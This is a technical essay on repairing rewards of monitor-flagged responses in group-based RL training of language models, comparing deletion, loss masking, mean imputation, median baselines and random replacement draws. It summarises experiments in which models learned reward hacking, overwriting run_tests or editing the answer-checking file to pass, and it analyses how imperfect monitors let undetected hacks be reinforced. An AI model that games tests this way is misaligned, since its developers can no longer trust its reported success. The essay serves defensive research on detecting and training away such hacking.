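When the trainer audits all passes together, it catches nothing half of the time. The rewards are then 0s and 1s with a σ of 0.48, so dividing by σ roughly doubles the push toward hacks. In the other half, the penalties partly offset their own effect by raising σ to 0.78, so dividing by σ enlarges the push against hacks by only 28%.

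The better of the two random designs can also change with the size of the penalty. Li and colleagues calculate an example with a group of sixteen that has ten passes, eight of them hacks. A pass earns 3.5, a failure earns 0.5, and each pass has a 40% chance of an audit. If caught hacks receive 0, auditing the whole group together gives a lower expected hack mass than separate audits, 0.116 against 0.132. If they receive −11.5, separate audits give the lower value, −0.149 against +0.033. In two pairs of training runs with the heavy penalty, separate audits did better, as calculated, ending with hack rates 32 and 39 percentage points lower.

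Normalization can reverse the expected direction of an update. Gupta (2026), in *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates*, compares an action that always earns 0.9 with a risky action that earns 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The model chooses each action half the time. The risky action has the lower mean, so the true gradient, −0.025, points away from it. In groups of 64, the centered update is −0.0246, but if all risky choices in a group share one random result, the normalized update is +0.298. Such a group contains only two reward values, so dividing by σ removes the size of their difference and keeps its sign. The risky action earns 0.1 more four times out of five and 0.9 less the fifth time, but after normalization these differences are equally large. If each risky choice gets its own random result, the normalized update has the correct sign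 in groups of 32 or more, but not in groups of 16 or fewer.

Gupta studied software that reuses stored results, but the calculation applies directly to replacing rewards. If the risky action represents a flagged response and its result represents a random replacement value, the centered update is the v − u formula averaged over the number of flagged responses. Under normalization, a replacement value that is usually slightly above the siblings' reward and occasionally far below it can therefore make flagged responses more likely, even when its average is below the siblings' reward.

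Dividing by σ changes the objective even when the rewards are accurate. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, explain that for pass-or-fail rewards and large groups, the update follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √p instead of that of the success rate p. Liu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning usually normalizes advantages over an entire batch rather than for each question. One repaired reward would barely change a σ computed from hundreds of responses, so the linear results should hold approximately. They hold exactly for centered advantages, but they apply only to the gradient. Li and colleagues point out that gradient clipping and adaptive optimizers transform the gradient nonlinearly, so two repairs with the same expected gradient can still change the model's parameters differently.

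## Deleting flagged responses

The simplest way to handle a flagged response is to delete it. Deletion needs no replacement value, and a false positive removes a good example from training but doesn't push the model away from it. However, the model learns only from comparisons among the unflagged responses, which can be misleading if the flags depend on the responses' content.

### What the trainer leaves out

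In full deletion, the trainer computes the group mean and standard deviation from the unflagged responses alone and gives the flagged ones zero weight in the policy loss. Wong and colleagues call this screening. In their version, deleted responses still count toward the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

A common shortcut is to compute advantages from the whole group, suspect rewards included, and only then mask the flagged responses in the loss. A more drastic option is to drop every group that contains a flag. In the group of eight, where the monitor flagged two of the three hacks, the results are:

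| Method | Flagged hacks | Unflagged passes | Failures | Push on hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss masking only | 0 | +0.375 | −0.625 | +0.082 |
| Full deletion | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.063 |
| Dropping the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the update to the number for hacks in the softmax model from the first section, with a hack probability of 3/8. Loss masking gives a larger push than expected from its hack mass of 0.047, because its advantages don't sum to zero. The flagged hacks raised the group mean, so the six retained responses have a total advantage of −0.75, and the update makes them collectively less likely. Some of the probability they lose goes to the flagged hacks. Replacing the flagged rewards with the contaminated group mean gives the same net push. On average, under loss masking, flagged responses still get a fraction f of the push they would have received with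 no repair, where f is the fraction of the group that the monitor flagged.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* trains two add-on modules and keeps only one of them at the end. It gives flagged responses zero weight in the kept module's loss and leaves them out of the group mean, but includes them in the standard deviation, σ. Including them in σ affects only the size of the update, though the difference can be large when many responses are flagged. Suppose a group of 16 has seven failures, eight flagged hacks and one missed hack. The missed hack's normalized advantage is 2.65 if σ comes from the eight unflagged responses, and 1.76 if it comes from all 16.

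### When deletion keeps the direction of the update

If flags are unrelated to the responses (MCAR), deletion makes the expected centered update smaller but does not change its direction. To see this, write g_i for ∇log π(y_i | x) and express the update as a sum over pairs of responses:

Σ (r_i − r̄) g_i = (1/K) Σ_{i<j} (r_i − r_j)(g_i − g_j).

Each pair of responses pushes the model toward the one with the higher reward and away from the other. If random deletion keeps n of the K responses, a given pair survives with probability n(n − 1)/[K(K − 1)], and the divisor in front of the sum changes from K to n. Multiplying the survival probability by K/n gives a factor of (n − 1)/(K − 1) for every pair. Keeping six of eight responses therefore shrinks the expected update to 5/7 of its original size. Dividing the loss by six instead of eight raises it to about 95% of the original.

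This result is exact for one prompt with centered advantages. Across a batch, prompts with more random flags count for less, which can change the direction of the overall update. Random deletion also does not correct the rewards it keeps. In the group of eight, deleting two responses at random would reduce the expected hack mass only from 0.141 to 0.100.

Informative flags remove some kinds of pairs more often than others. Let φ(y) be the probability that the monitor flags response y, and suppose that it depends only on the prompt and the text. The retained responses are then a sample from

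q(y) = π(y)(1 − φ(y))/Z,

where Z is the probability that a response escapes the flag. Taking logs, log q = log π + log(1 − φ) − log Z. The middle term doesn't depend on the model's parameters, and the gradient of log Z is the same for every response, so centering removes it. The expected update under full deletion is therefore proportional to

∇ E[ r | unflagged ].

Deletion trains the model to raise the average recorded reward of unflagged responses, regardless of how many there are. The gradient direction is right when flags are random, because this average then equals the average over all responses, but it can be badly wrong when flags are informative. Suppose a monitor flags every hack. A model that hacks 90% of the time and solves half of the remaining exercises scores 0.5 on this objective, the same as a model that never hacks and solves half of all exercises, although the first model's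 true success rate is 5% and the second's is 50%.

Dropping every group that contains a flagged response doesn't help. A group without flags is K draws from q, so its expected update has the same direction as under full deletion, and only the weight of each prompt changes. Dropping groups can also discard most of the data. If the monitor flags each response to a prompt independently with probability 5%, 44% of groups of 16 remain, and at 20% only 3% do.

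### Over-length masking

Trainers also delete responses for being too long, and this practice provides the clearest evidence of how this objective behaves. Training systems cut off responses that reach a length limit, usually before they give an answer. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that scoring these responses as failures adds noise, because their reasoning may have been sound. Masking them in the loss made training more stable and raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, from 30 to 36. The recipe also includes a penalty that grows as a response approaches the length limit.

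kalomaze (2026), in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, objects that this makes training differ from deployment, where nobody filters out the long responses. "Masking does not induce pressure," the post argues, so the model has no reason to avoid whatever the trainer masks. Harder problems also tend to need longer reasoning, so a length mask removes them disproportionately. As a possible case, kalomaze points to Open-R1, a Hugging Face project in which rewards went up while test scores went down, but acknowledges that there are too many other differences to blame the mask.

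The objection is slightly too strong for *DAPO* itself, which computes advantages before masking. As kalomaze argues, this adds a further bias, but it also keeps some pressure against long responses. Their low rewards pull down the group mean, which raises the advantages of the responses that remain. By the earlier calculation, a fraction f of the original pressure survives, where f is the share of the group that is too long. If that share is 5%, only 5% of the pressure survives, which is probably too little to matter.

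He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, tested the mask more directly by comparing loss masking with full deletion of the truncated responses. With full deletion, accuracy among the retained responses rose, but overall accuracy fell and the model ran into the length limit more often. They called this a form of reward hacking, and the objective above predicts it. For example, a model might go from finishing half of its responses with 40% accuracy to finishing a quarter of them with 60% accuracy. Deletion counts this as an improvement, although the model's overall success rate has dropped from 20% to 15%.

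He and colleagues had a good reason to try masking truncated responses, because they planned to raise the length limit in later stages, when some of those responses might have turned out to be correct. But they found that treating truncated responses as failures did not limit later improvement and made the model use fewer tokens, so they left masking out of their final recipe. The case for deleting hacks is even weaker, because raising the length limit doesn't make a hack correct.

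### Why zero advantage is not zero change

With pass-or-fail rewards, full deletion cannot make the hack mass negative, because a missed hack's recorded reward of 1 is at least as high as the unflagged mean. At best, the hack mass is zero, which happens only when the monitor misses no hacks or every unflagged response in the group passes.

Even when the monitor catches every hack, deletion can make hacks more likely. Suppose it flags all three hacks in the group of eight. The two correct answers then get an advantage of +0.6 each, and the three failures get −0.4 each. In the softmax model, the logit for correct answers rises by 0.15 times the step size, the logit for failures falls by the same amount, and the logit for hacks doesn't change. Because the model produces failures more often than correct answers, lowering the logit for failures frees more probability than raising the logit for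 correct answers uses up. Hacks get a share of the difference, so their log-probability rises by 0.019 times the step size. With true rewards, it would fall by 0.070 times the step size. In this model, perfect deletion makes hacks more likely on any prompt where failures are more common than correct answers.

A neural network adds a more important effect, because all responses share its parameters. To first order, a step of size η changes the log-probability of a hack h by

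(η/K) Σ A_i (g_i · g_h),

where the dot product is large and positive for responses that the network produces in similar ways. Deletion removes only the terms for the flagged responses. A correct answer that also overwrites the test function has a positive advantage and probably a large dot product with a hack, so reinforcing it also reinforces the hack.

### Screening against penalties

*Steering RL Training* compared deletion with penalties in the run_tests environment. Each condition had three 200-step training runs of Qwen3-4B, with different random seeds and groups of 16. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. Without intervention, it found the loophole within 80 to 100 steps, and by the end it hacked in about 79% of responses to test problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem but defined its own test function anyway.

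The experiment used five monitors. One had exact labels, two had labels randomly flipped to 90% or 70% accuracy, one was a probe, and one was a judge based on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. Each monitor controlled either screening or a penalty equal to the reward for passing the tests. Under the penalty, a caught hack earned the same as an honest failure, so with exact labels the penalty amounts to training on true rewards.

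With exact labels, the hacking rate was about 0% under the penalty and 0.9% under screening. Both methods produced models that programmed better than a control model trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers. Although 0.9% is far below 79%, hacking increased slowly during the screening runs, even though no hack ever contributed to an update. Attempted hacks (responses that try to overwrite the test function) also persisted and grew under screening, but not under the penalty. According to the post, screening leaves correlated behaviors in place, and these promote hacking indirectly.

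Selection may be one source of this growth. Suppose the model solves 20% of exercises whether or not it overwrites run_tests, and its own version of the function always passes. Of 100 responses that overwrite run_tests, 20 have correct code and stay, while the other 80 are hacks and a perfect monitor deletes them. Of 100 honest responses, 20 pass, 80 fail, and all of them stay. The unflagged mean is 40/120, or 0.33. The remaining responses that overwrite run_tests are all correct, so their total advantage is +13.3, against −13.3 for the honest ones, although both kinds were correct equally often before deletion. With true rewards, both totals would be zero. Deletion thus teaches the model to overwrite run_tests, which produces a hack whenever the model cannot solve the exercise.

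When monitors were 90% or 70% accurate, penalties reduced hacking more than screening did, but they did more damage to what the model learned about coding. Across all monitors, after adjusting for accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more test problems than those trained with penalties (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). This fits the algebra, since deleting a wrongly flagged correct answer removes its positive advantage, whereas penalizing it can make that advantage negative. Both methods did worse with less accurate monitors.

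Penalties worked better than screening with the realistic monitors. With the probe, one of the three screening runs and none of the penalty runs ended in reward hacking. With the judge, which was only about 50% accurate at identifying hacks during training, two of the three screening runs ended in reward hacking. Across all monitors, the final model hacked on more than 20% of test responses in four of 15 screening runs and one of 15 penalty runs. That is weak evidence by itself, because a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in three if the methods were equally good. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), a later conference paper that added a medical conversation environment, also emphasizes how much results varied across runs.

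Some of the screening failures came from deleting too many responses. In one run, the probe flagged over half of them, leaving a small effective batch with few correct answers, so the undetected hacks strongly influenced each update. In another, the judge flagged nearly all responses, until hacks made up almost 100% of those that remained. The conditional objective does not prevent this, because a batch of undetected hacks has a perfect average reward.

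### Down-weighting instead of deleting

A trainer who is unsure about a response can reduce its influence without removing it. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores each response in two ways and gives it a weight between 0 and 1. The weight falls as the training score rises further above the second score. In the paper's experiment on medical questions, a response kept its full weight until the gap reached about 0.16, and its weight was down to 0.07 at a gap of 0.3.

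Their analysis shows that the effect of the weights depends on when the trainer applies them. Take a group of eight in which one suspicious response has a high reward and a weight of 0.01, and the other seven have a reward of 0. If the trainer applies the weight after normalizing, the suspicious advantage drops from 2.65 to 0.026, but, as with loss masking, the other seven keep the −0.38 that the suspicious reward caused. Using the weights in the mean and standard deviation as well shrinks the advantages of the seven to −0.038, but leaves the suspicious response with 0.26 because the weighted standard deviation also shrinks. *STAR-GRPO* replaces both statistics with a robust fit that limits the suspicious advantage to 0.01 and the others to 0.0014. It also skips a group if too little of its weight remains, without increasing the weight of the other groups to compensate.

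On the medical questions, an independent judge's score rose from 0.27 with ordinary GRPO to 0.32, while the score that training optimized fell from 0.56 to 0.55. A second experiment, on a reward model that reads the policy's tokens incorrectly, also had good results, but it is weaker evidence about weighting because the method optimized the trustworthy score while the baseline optimized the corrupt one, and the average weight never fell below 0.98.

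Ono and colleagues instead down-weight responses whose advantage would change sign if the reward model changed slightly. They use learned reward models, which predict which responses people prefer, and calculate Δ, the smallest change to the model's final layer that would flip the sign of a response's advantage. They then multiply the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is a threshold set from the current batch. If Δ is smaller than ε, the factor is negative and the update reverses direction, which goes further than deletion. In a summarization task with a one-billion-parameter model, the method's summaries beat human-written ones 60% of the time, compared with 21% for Dr. GRPO. With a different model of 1.5 billion parameters, the two methods were about equal, at 66% and 67%. Ono and colleagues note that their method targets only errors of sign, and that training still collapsed when the penalty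 for drifting from the reference model was too small. The method also doesn't carry over directly to unit tests, which have no final layer to vary.

Giving each response a weight between 0 and 1 has the same basic limitation as deletion. If the trainer uses the weights in both the group mean and the loss, without dividing by σ, the weights replace 1 − φ(y) in the formula for q. Training then maximizes a weighted average reward, which still gives the model no incentive to produce fewer suspicious responses.

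### Filtering before reinforcement learning

Deletion is easier to justify in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to copy a fixed set of example responses. Each example makes the model more likely to produce that response, and there is no group mean for a hack to distort, so deleting the hack removes its direct effect completely.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, show how much this can matter. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target and write the answer in a code file, but it can also edit the file that checks the answer. They collected 16,000 example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. About 1.2% of these were hacks that o4-mini had produced unprompted. After fine-tuning on all 15,599 solutions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a hacking rate near zero, which rose to over 96% during reinforcement learning. Without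 the fine-tuning, the same model did not learn to hack.

When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the examples and repeated the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition. Exploiting the loophole would still have earned the full reward, but the model apparently never started doing it. Their filter relied on an exact check of every example, which is practical for a fixed dataset because the developer only has to do it once. The filter also cannot prevent hacking by a model that finds the loophole by itself, as two of the eight models they tested without fine-tuning did.

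Data filtered by outcome can also retain the habits that lead to hacking. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a 2025 LessWrong post, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test, and told it to pass the tests even if that meant writing a special case for the incorrect one. The model wrote a special case 28% of the time. The researchers kept only honest solutions, which they checked with a language model and by hand, and fine-tuned the model on these without the instruction. On new problems of the same type, the model hacked more than it had before fine-tuning.

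The retained solutions were honest, but half of the reasoning traces mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* concludes that fine-tuning reinforced this reasoning. The change of prompt was essential, since fine-tuning on the same solutions with the instruction left in reduced hacking. When other OpenAI models were trained on the same data, hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates. Each of these models still hacked more than when the prompt stayed the same. Readers suggested training on the answers without the reasoning, and the author agreed that this would be a valuable test of the explanation. The result doesn't transfer directly to ordinary deletion during reinforcement learning, which doesn't change the prompt, but it shows that a set of responses with no hacks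 can still teach a model to hack.

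## Filling in an average reward

A trainer can keep a flagged response in the group and replace its reward with an average. Statisticians call this *mean imputation* and mostly advise against it. In group-based training, its effect depends on which average the trainer uses and whether the algorithm divides by the standard deviation.

### What mean imputation does to data

*Ad-hoc solutions*, part of a textbook on missing data, demonstrates mean imputation on daily ozone measurements from 1973, 24% of which are missing. Filling every gap with the mean lowers the standard deviation from 33 to 28.7 and the correlation between ozone and solar radiation from 0.35 to 0.30.

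Both changes have the same cause. A filled-in value equals the mean, so it adds nothing to the sum of squared deviations, but it still counts in the divisor. If n of K values are observed, the variance is multiplied by n/K and the standard deviation by √(n/K). For the ozone data, n/K is 0.76 and its square root is 0.87, which accounts for the fall in standard deviation from 33 to about 28.7. The covariance with solar radiation is also multiplied by about n/K. Dividing it by the smaller standard deviation leaves the correlation at roughly 0.87 of its old value.

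According to the textbook, mean imputation "should be avoided in general". It gives the correct mean only if rewards are missing completely at random (MCAR). Even then, it biases regression slopes, whereas deletion does not.

The error in slopes is less serious for a policy gradient. With g_i for ∇log π(y_i | x), the centered update for one prompt is (1/K) Σ (r_i − r̄) g_i, which is the covariance between the rewards and the gradients. Filling in the unflagged mean, u, multiplies the covariance among the unflagged responses by n/K, the fraction of responses that are unflagged. This makes the update smaller without changing its direction, whereas a survey slope that is too small is a wrong estimate. The other fault remains, because flags are rarely random and u can be a poor estimate of the rewards the flagged responses should have received.

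### The same update as deletion, at a different size

With centered advantages, filling in u gives the same policy gradient as full deletion (see the earlier table of repairs). The flagged responses have zero advantage, so the trainer can skip the gradient computation for them. *MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) also skips this computation for the one zero-advantage response in each group.

Normalized advantages differ from those under deletion because imputation shrinks σ. The sum of squared deviations is the same, but the divisor is K instead of n. Every unflagged advantage is therefore √(K/n) times as large, or √((K − 1)/(n − 1)) times if the software uses the sample formula, which divides by one less than the number of values. *TAP* (2026), a paper on training models to carry out tasks safely, points out that the squared normalized advantages in a group always sum to the group size. The flagged responses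 contribute zeros, so the squared advantages of the unflagged responses must sum to K.

In the group of eight, six responses are unflagged, three of them passes and three failures. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that with pass-or-fail rewards, the normalized advantage of a pass is the square root of failures divided by passes. After deletion, that is √(3/3) = 1. After imputation, it is √(8/6) times as large, or 1.155. With the sample standard deviation, the factor is √(7/5), or 1.183.

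The comparison also depends on how the trainer averages the loss. After deletion, the trainer may still divide by eight, or it may divide by six. The table shows the missed hack's weight in the update, which is its advantage divided by the loss divisor.

| Method | Loss divided by | Centered | Normalized | Normalized, sample formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 8 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.114 |
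| Filling in u | 8 | 0.063 | 0.144 | 0.135 |
| Deletion | 6 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.152 |

With normalization, the size of imputation's update falls between those of the two versions of deletion. It is √(K/n) times the update from deletion with the loss divided by K, and √(n/K) times the update from deletion with the loss divided by n. If the loss is averaged over tokens, as in the experiments of Li and colleagues, response lengths also matter. If the two flagged responses contain 40% of the group's tokens, removing those tokens from the divisor makes the update 1.67 times as large, compared with 1.33 times when the loss is averaged over responses.

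The factor √(K/n) varies from prompt to prompt and is largest where the monitor flagged the most responses. A constant factor would hardly matter, since the learning rate could absorb it and optimizers such as Adam largely cancel it. In the earlier group of 16, with seven failures, eight flagged hacks and one missed hack, the missed hack has a normalized advantage of 2.65 under deletion. Filling in u raises this to 3.74, almost the 3.87 that a single pass among 16 responses would get. Many flags on a prompt suggest that hacking is common there, so the extra weight may often go to groups that contain missed hacks.

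A trainer can avoid this by computing σ from the unflagged responses only, or by not dividing by σ at all. Sharing one σ across the batch is another option, since imputation then multiplies every prompt's advantages by the same factor. Tian and colleagues do this in their weighting method, which fits a separate center for each prompt but a single scale for all of them.

No published experiment appears to have tested replacing flagged rewards with the group mean. Wong and colleagues used their monitors to penalize or screen responses, and Chasalow and colleagues imputed missing states, not rewards. The best available evidence is therefore indirect and comes from the experiments on deletion. Those results would apply exactly to mean imputation if advantages were only centered and the loss divisor stayed the same. But Wong and colleagues also divided their advantages by σ, which they computed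 without the flagged responses, so filling in u in their runs would have given more weight to heavily flagged groups.

### Which average to use

Replacing flagged rewards with the unflagged group mean, u, pushes flagged responses neither up nor down. Li and colleagues prove that when all hacks in a group receive the same reward, the hack mass is zero if that reward equals the mean reward of the other responses, with or without normalization. They also prove that the hack mass never falls as the hacks' reward rises. If a monitor flags exactly the hacks, u is therefore the replacement value at which the hack mass is zero.

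The mean of the whole group, suspect rewards included, is easier to use because the training code already computes it. As under loss masking, a fraction f of the original push on flagged responses remains, so each flagged hack in the group of eight still gets a push of +0.094. The repair is therefore weakest when hacks are most common. Repeatedly recomputing the group mean and filling it in again gives 0.625, 0.531, 0.508 and so on, approaching u.

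Normalization can make this repair useless. Suppose the model cannot solve an exercise, and its eight responses are five unflagged failures and three flagged hacks. Filling in the group mean of 0.375 reduces the centered advantage of each hack from 0.625 to 0.234, but the normalized advantage stays at 1.29 because, as in Gupta's example, the group has only two reward values. Any replacement above 0 gives the same normalized advantage, so repeating the replacement doesn't help. Filling in u, which is 0 here, reduces the hacks' advantage to 0.

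A trainer might instead use the mean unflagged reward of the whole batch, which is less noisy because it comes from many more responses. However, *CoRPO* (2025) points out that the group baseline measures performance against sampled peers, not absolute correctness. A reward that is average for the batch is high compared with other responses to a hard prompt and low compared with other responses to an easy one.

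To see how large the effect can be, suppose a batch has one hard prompt and one easy prompt, with 100 responses to each. The monitor flags 90% of hacks and 5% of correct answers.

| | Hard prompt | Easy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, hacks, failures | 5, 20, 75 | 90, 2, 8 |
| Share of flagged responses that are correct | 1% | 71% |
| Unflagged mean, u | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Average flagged advantage, batch mean (0.53) filled in | +0.36 | −0.36 |
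| Average flagged advantage, u filled in | 0 | 0 |
| Average flagged advantage, true rewards | −0.04 | −0.19 |

Filling in the batch mean reinforces flagged responses on the hard prompt, where nearly all of them are hacks, and penalizes them on the easy prompt, where most are correct. Reinforcing hacks is also most dangerous on hard prompts. When Wong and colleagues trained without a monitor on problems that the model initially solved 20% of the time, every run ended in reward hacking. On an easier set, which the model initially solved 49% of the time, 60% of runs did. They compared training sets rather than prompts within one set, but the result fits the expectation that hacking is most likely to take hold where honest answers rarely pass.

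### Using a median

The median is a standard choice when a few extreme values might distort a mean. Kim proposed it as the baseline for small groups, where one unusual reward can shift the mean enough to reverse the sign of other responses' advantages. *MC-GRPO* samples one extra response, subtracts the group median instead of the mean, and divides by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the rewards from the group median. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Qwen3-1.7B reached 83.5% accuracy with MC-GRPO and 78.9% with ordinary GRPO when each prompt had two responses. With eight responses, the methods were nearly equal, at 84.6% and 84.5%.

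These experiments concern sampling noise, not corrupt rewards, and a median baseline by itself does little to counter hacks. If one of eight responses is a hack and the other seven are failures, the median reward is 0. Using the median instead of the mean changes the failures' advantage from −0.125 to 0, but it also raises the hack's advantage from +0.875 to +1.

In the group of eight used throughout, five responses have a recorded reward of 1, so the median is 1. Subtracting it gives hacks and correct answers an advantage of 0 and failures an advantage of −1. The advantages sum to −3, and in the softmax model hacks gain part of the probability that the failures lose, even though the hack mass is zero. The net push toward hacks is +0.141, the same as with the mean baseline. Baseline theory predicts this result, because subtracting the same number from every reward in a group cannot correct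 the differences between them.

The median works better as a replacement value, provided that most of the group failed. For a lone flagged hack among seven failures, filling in the group median of 0 removes the hack's advantage, while filling in the contaminated group mean of 0.125 leaves it with an advantage of +0.109. But once passes outnumber failures, the median is 1 and the replacement changes nothing. This can happen even when hacks are a minority. The group of eight has only three, but the two correct answers bring the number of passes to five.

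Taking the median of only the unflagged rewards keeps flagged hacks out of the calculation, but with pass-or-fail rewards the result jumps between 0 and 1. If four of six unflagged responses passed, the median is 1 and their mean u is 0.67, so a flagged response would get +0.25. The median absolute deviation is always zero in a group with an odd number of pass-or-fail rewards, because more than half of the responses lie on the median. Only the small constant that *MC-GRPO* adds to the denominator then prevents division by zero, and dividing by it makes the minority's advantages very large. The method needs finer-grained rewards or a minimum scale.

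### Groups with few usable rewards

If all unflagged responses have the same reward, filling in u gives every response in the group that reward, so the prompt produces no update. The proof in *BV-Blend* (2026) relies on a small positive constant in the denominator of the normalized advantage. Without it, the formula gives 0/0, so the code must explicitly set the advantages to zero, as Li and colleagues do.

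Flags make such groups more common. If 5% of unflagged responses to a prompt pass, a group of 16 without flags has no passes 44% of the time. If eight are flagged, the remaining eight have no passes 66% of the time. Wong and colleagues report that heavy screening sharply increased the number of groups with no usable comparison. Filling in u has the same effect.

A single unflagged response also gives no update, because u equals that response's reward. Imputation is slightly more convenient here because the sample standard deviation of one value is undefined, so code for deletion has to handle that case separately. With two unflagged responses in a group of eight, a pass and a failure, deletion gives normalized advantages of ±1 and imputation gives ±2. Imputation's larger update depends on a single comparison, and the pass may be a missed hack. With weights of only 0 and 1, Tian and colleagues'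 rule for skipping unreliable groups would amount to requiring a minimum number of unflagged responses.

When every response is flagged, u does not exist. *JURY-RL* (2026) deals with a similar situation in training without answer labels. It tries to formally verify the most common answer in a group, but verification sometimes gives no verdict. Rewarding the majority answer anyway is risky under normalization. If 15 of 16 responses agree, the remaining one gets an advantage of −3.87, even if it is the only correct one. Giving all 16 responses a reward of zero produces no update.

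If every response in a group is flagged, keeping the recorded rewards would also mean judging suspect responses against one another. Filling in the same value for every response, whether the batch mean or another number, gives them all zero advantage. This is safer, but if the model hacks every time on some prompt and the monitor catches every hack, that prompt does not directly train the model to stop.

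## Replacing a flagged reward with a random draw

Filling in an average makes a group's rewards look less varied than they are. Statisticians often avoid this by filling each gap with a randomly drawn observed value. In group-based training, random draws add noise to the update. They can also add bias, depending on where the draws come from and whether the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, σ.

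### Hot decks and coin flips

When a survey respondent skips a question, *hot-deck imputation* copies the answer of another respondent, called the donor. The name dates from the era of punched cards and indicates that donors and recipients belong to the same dataset, according to *Multiple imputation methods*, a case study of gold prices. For a flagged reward, the natural donors are the unflagged responses in the same group. In the group of eight, three of the six unflagged responses passed, so each flagged hack has an even chance of receiving a 1.

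A simpler method is to replace each flagged reward with a coin flip. With pass-or-fail rewards, a coin that lands on 1 with probability u, the unflagged mean, is equivalent to a sibling draw in which one sibling's reward can be copied to several flagged responses. A trainer might instead set the probability to the recorded pass rate of the whole group, including suspect rewards, or use a fair coin. As before, the average advantage of flagged responses depends on v − u, where v is now the average value of the draw. The table gives this advantage in three groups of eight, assuming that the flagged responses are hacks and that the easy prompt has no missed hacks.

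| Replacement | Hard prompt: 1 flagged, 7 failures | Group of eight: 2 flagged, 3 passes, 3 failures | Easy prompt: 1 flagged, 6 passes, 1 failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling draw, or coin set to u | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin set to the recorded pass rate | +0.11 | +0.09 | +0.02 |
| Fair coin | +0.44 | 0 | −0.31 |
| True rewards | 0 | −0.25 | −0.75 |

A fair coin favors flagged responses whenever fewer than half of their siblings pass, even though it treats passing and failing alike. On the hard prompt, it gives the hack, on average, half of the +0.875 it would have received with no repair.

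The fair coin also leaves a lasting incentive to hack. If the monitor catches 90% of hacks, a hack earns an average reward of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. Ignoring false positives, training then favors hacking on every prompt where honest answers pass less than 55% of the time.

### Why statisticians add randomness

The main reason to draw at random is to preserve the spread of the data, which *A survey on missing data in machine learning* calls its natural variability. In the group of eight, the six unflagged rewards have a variance of 0.25. Replacing the two flagged rewards with the mean of those six lowers the variance to 0.19, whereas replacing them with random draws from the six leaves it at 0.24 on average. Another advantage is that a donor's value is always plausible. *Comparison of methods to handle missing values in a binary index test*, a simulation study of diagnostic tests, notes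 that this advantage hardly matters when only two values are possible and that the theory behind random hot decks is not well developed.

The method works only if donors resemble recipients. *Sex-dependent predictors of binge drinking among males and females in North Dakota* filled in income for the 16% of respondents who had not given it, using donors with similar education, age, race, drinking habits and county income. It assumed that income was missing at random among respondents who were similar in these ways. A sibling draw matches donors only on the prompt. If the flag is informative, the rewards are missing not at random (MNAR) given the prompt alone. Observed and missing values then have different distributions, as Dumelle, Trangucci and colleagues (2025) explain in *Missing data in ecology*. The draw therefore reproduces the spread of the observed rewards rather than that of the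 missing ones, which are both 0 in the group of eight.

Matching donors more closely to the flagged response would make the replacement rewards worse. If the trainer matches on the recorded reward, every donor for a flagged pass has a reward of 1, so the draw changes nothing. If the trainer matches on the text, the unflagged response most similar to a hack may well be a missed hack, which also has a reward of 1.

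### The unflagged mean plus noise

With centered advantages, a sibling draw gives the same expected update as filling in u or deleting the flagged responses, so the expected hack mass in the group of eight is again +0.063.

To find the noise, suppose that m of the K responses are flagged and that each receives an independent draw with variance s². A flagged response's own draw enters its advantage with weight 1 − 1/K, because the draw also raises the group mean. Each of the other m − 1 draws enters with weight −1/K. The variance of a flagged advantage is therefore

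s²[(1 − 1/K)² + (m − 1)/K²].

For pass-or-fail rewards, s² = u(1 − u). In the group of eight, s² is 0.25 and the variance is 0.195, a standard deviation of 0.44. That is almost as large as the advantages of ±0.5 that the unflagged responses receive on average. The unflagged advantages are much steadier, with a variance of ms²/K² and a standard deviation of 0.09. The two draws can turn out in three ways:

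| Draws | Probability | Advantages of the flagged hacks | Hack mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 1/4 | +0.375 each | +0.141 |
| One 1, one 0 | 1/2 | +0.5 and −0.5 | +0.063 |
| Both 0 | 1/4 | −0.375 each | −0.016 |

A quarter of the time, the result is the same as with no repair. The noise largely cancels over many groups. Across 100 groups like this one, the average hack mass has a standard deviation of about 0.006, a tenth of its expected value. The noise cancels less for a kind of hack that appears only once in a batch, because no other draw offsets a lucky one. With centered advantages, this noise has no benefit.

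### Normalization brings back a small bias

Preserving the spread helps only when the algorithm divides by σ. Filling in u makes σ too small in heavily flagged groups. In the earlier group of 16 with eight flagged hacks, the missed hack's normalized advantage was 3.74 after filling in u and 2.65 after deletion. Sibling draws bring it to 2.89 on average, which removes most of the excess over deletion.

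However, flagged responses no longer have an expected advantage of exactly zero. If two of eight responses are flagged and two of the other six passed, each draw is 1 with probability 1/3.

| Draws | Probability | Average flagged advantage, centered | σ | Average flagged advantage, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 4/9 | −0.25 | 0.43 | −0.58 |
| One 1, one 0 | 4/9 | +0.125 | 0.48 | +0.26 |
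| Both 1 | 1/9 | +0.5 | 0.50 | +1.00 |
| Expected value | | 0 | | −0.03 |

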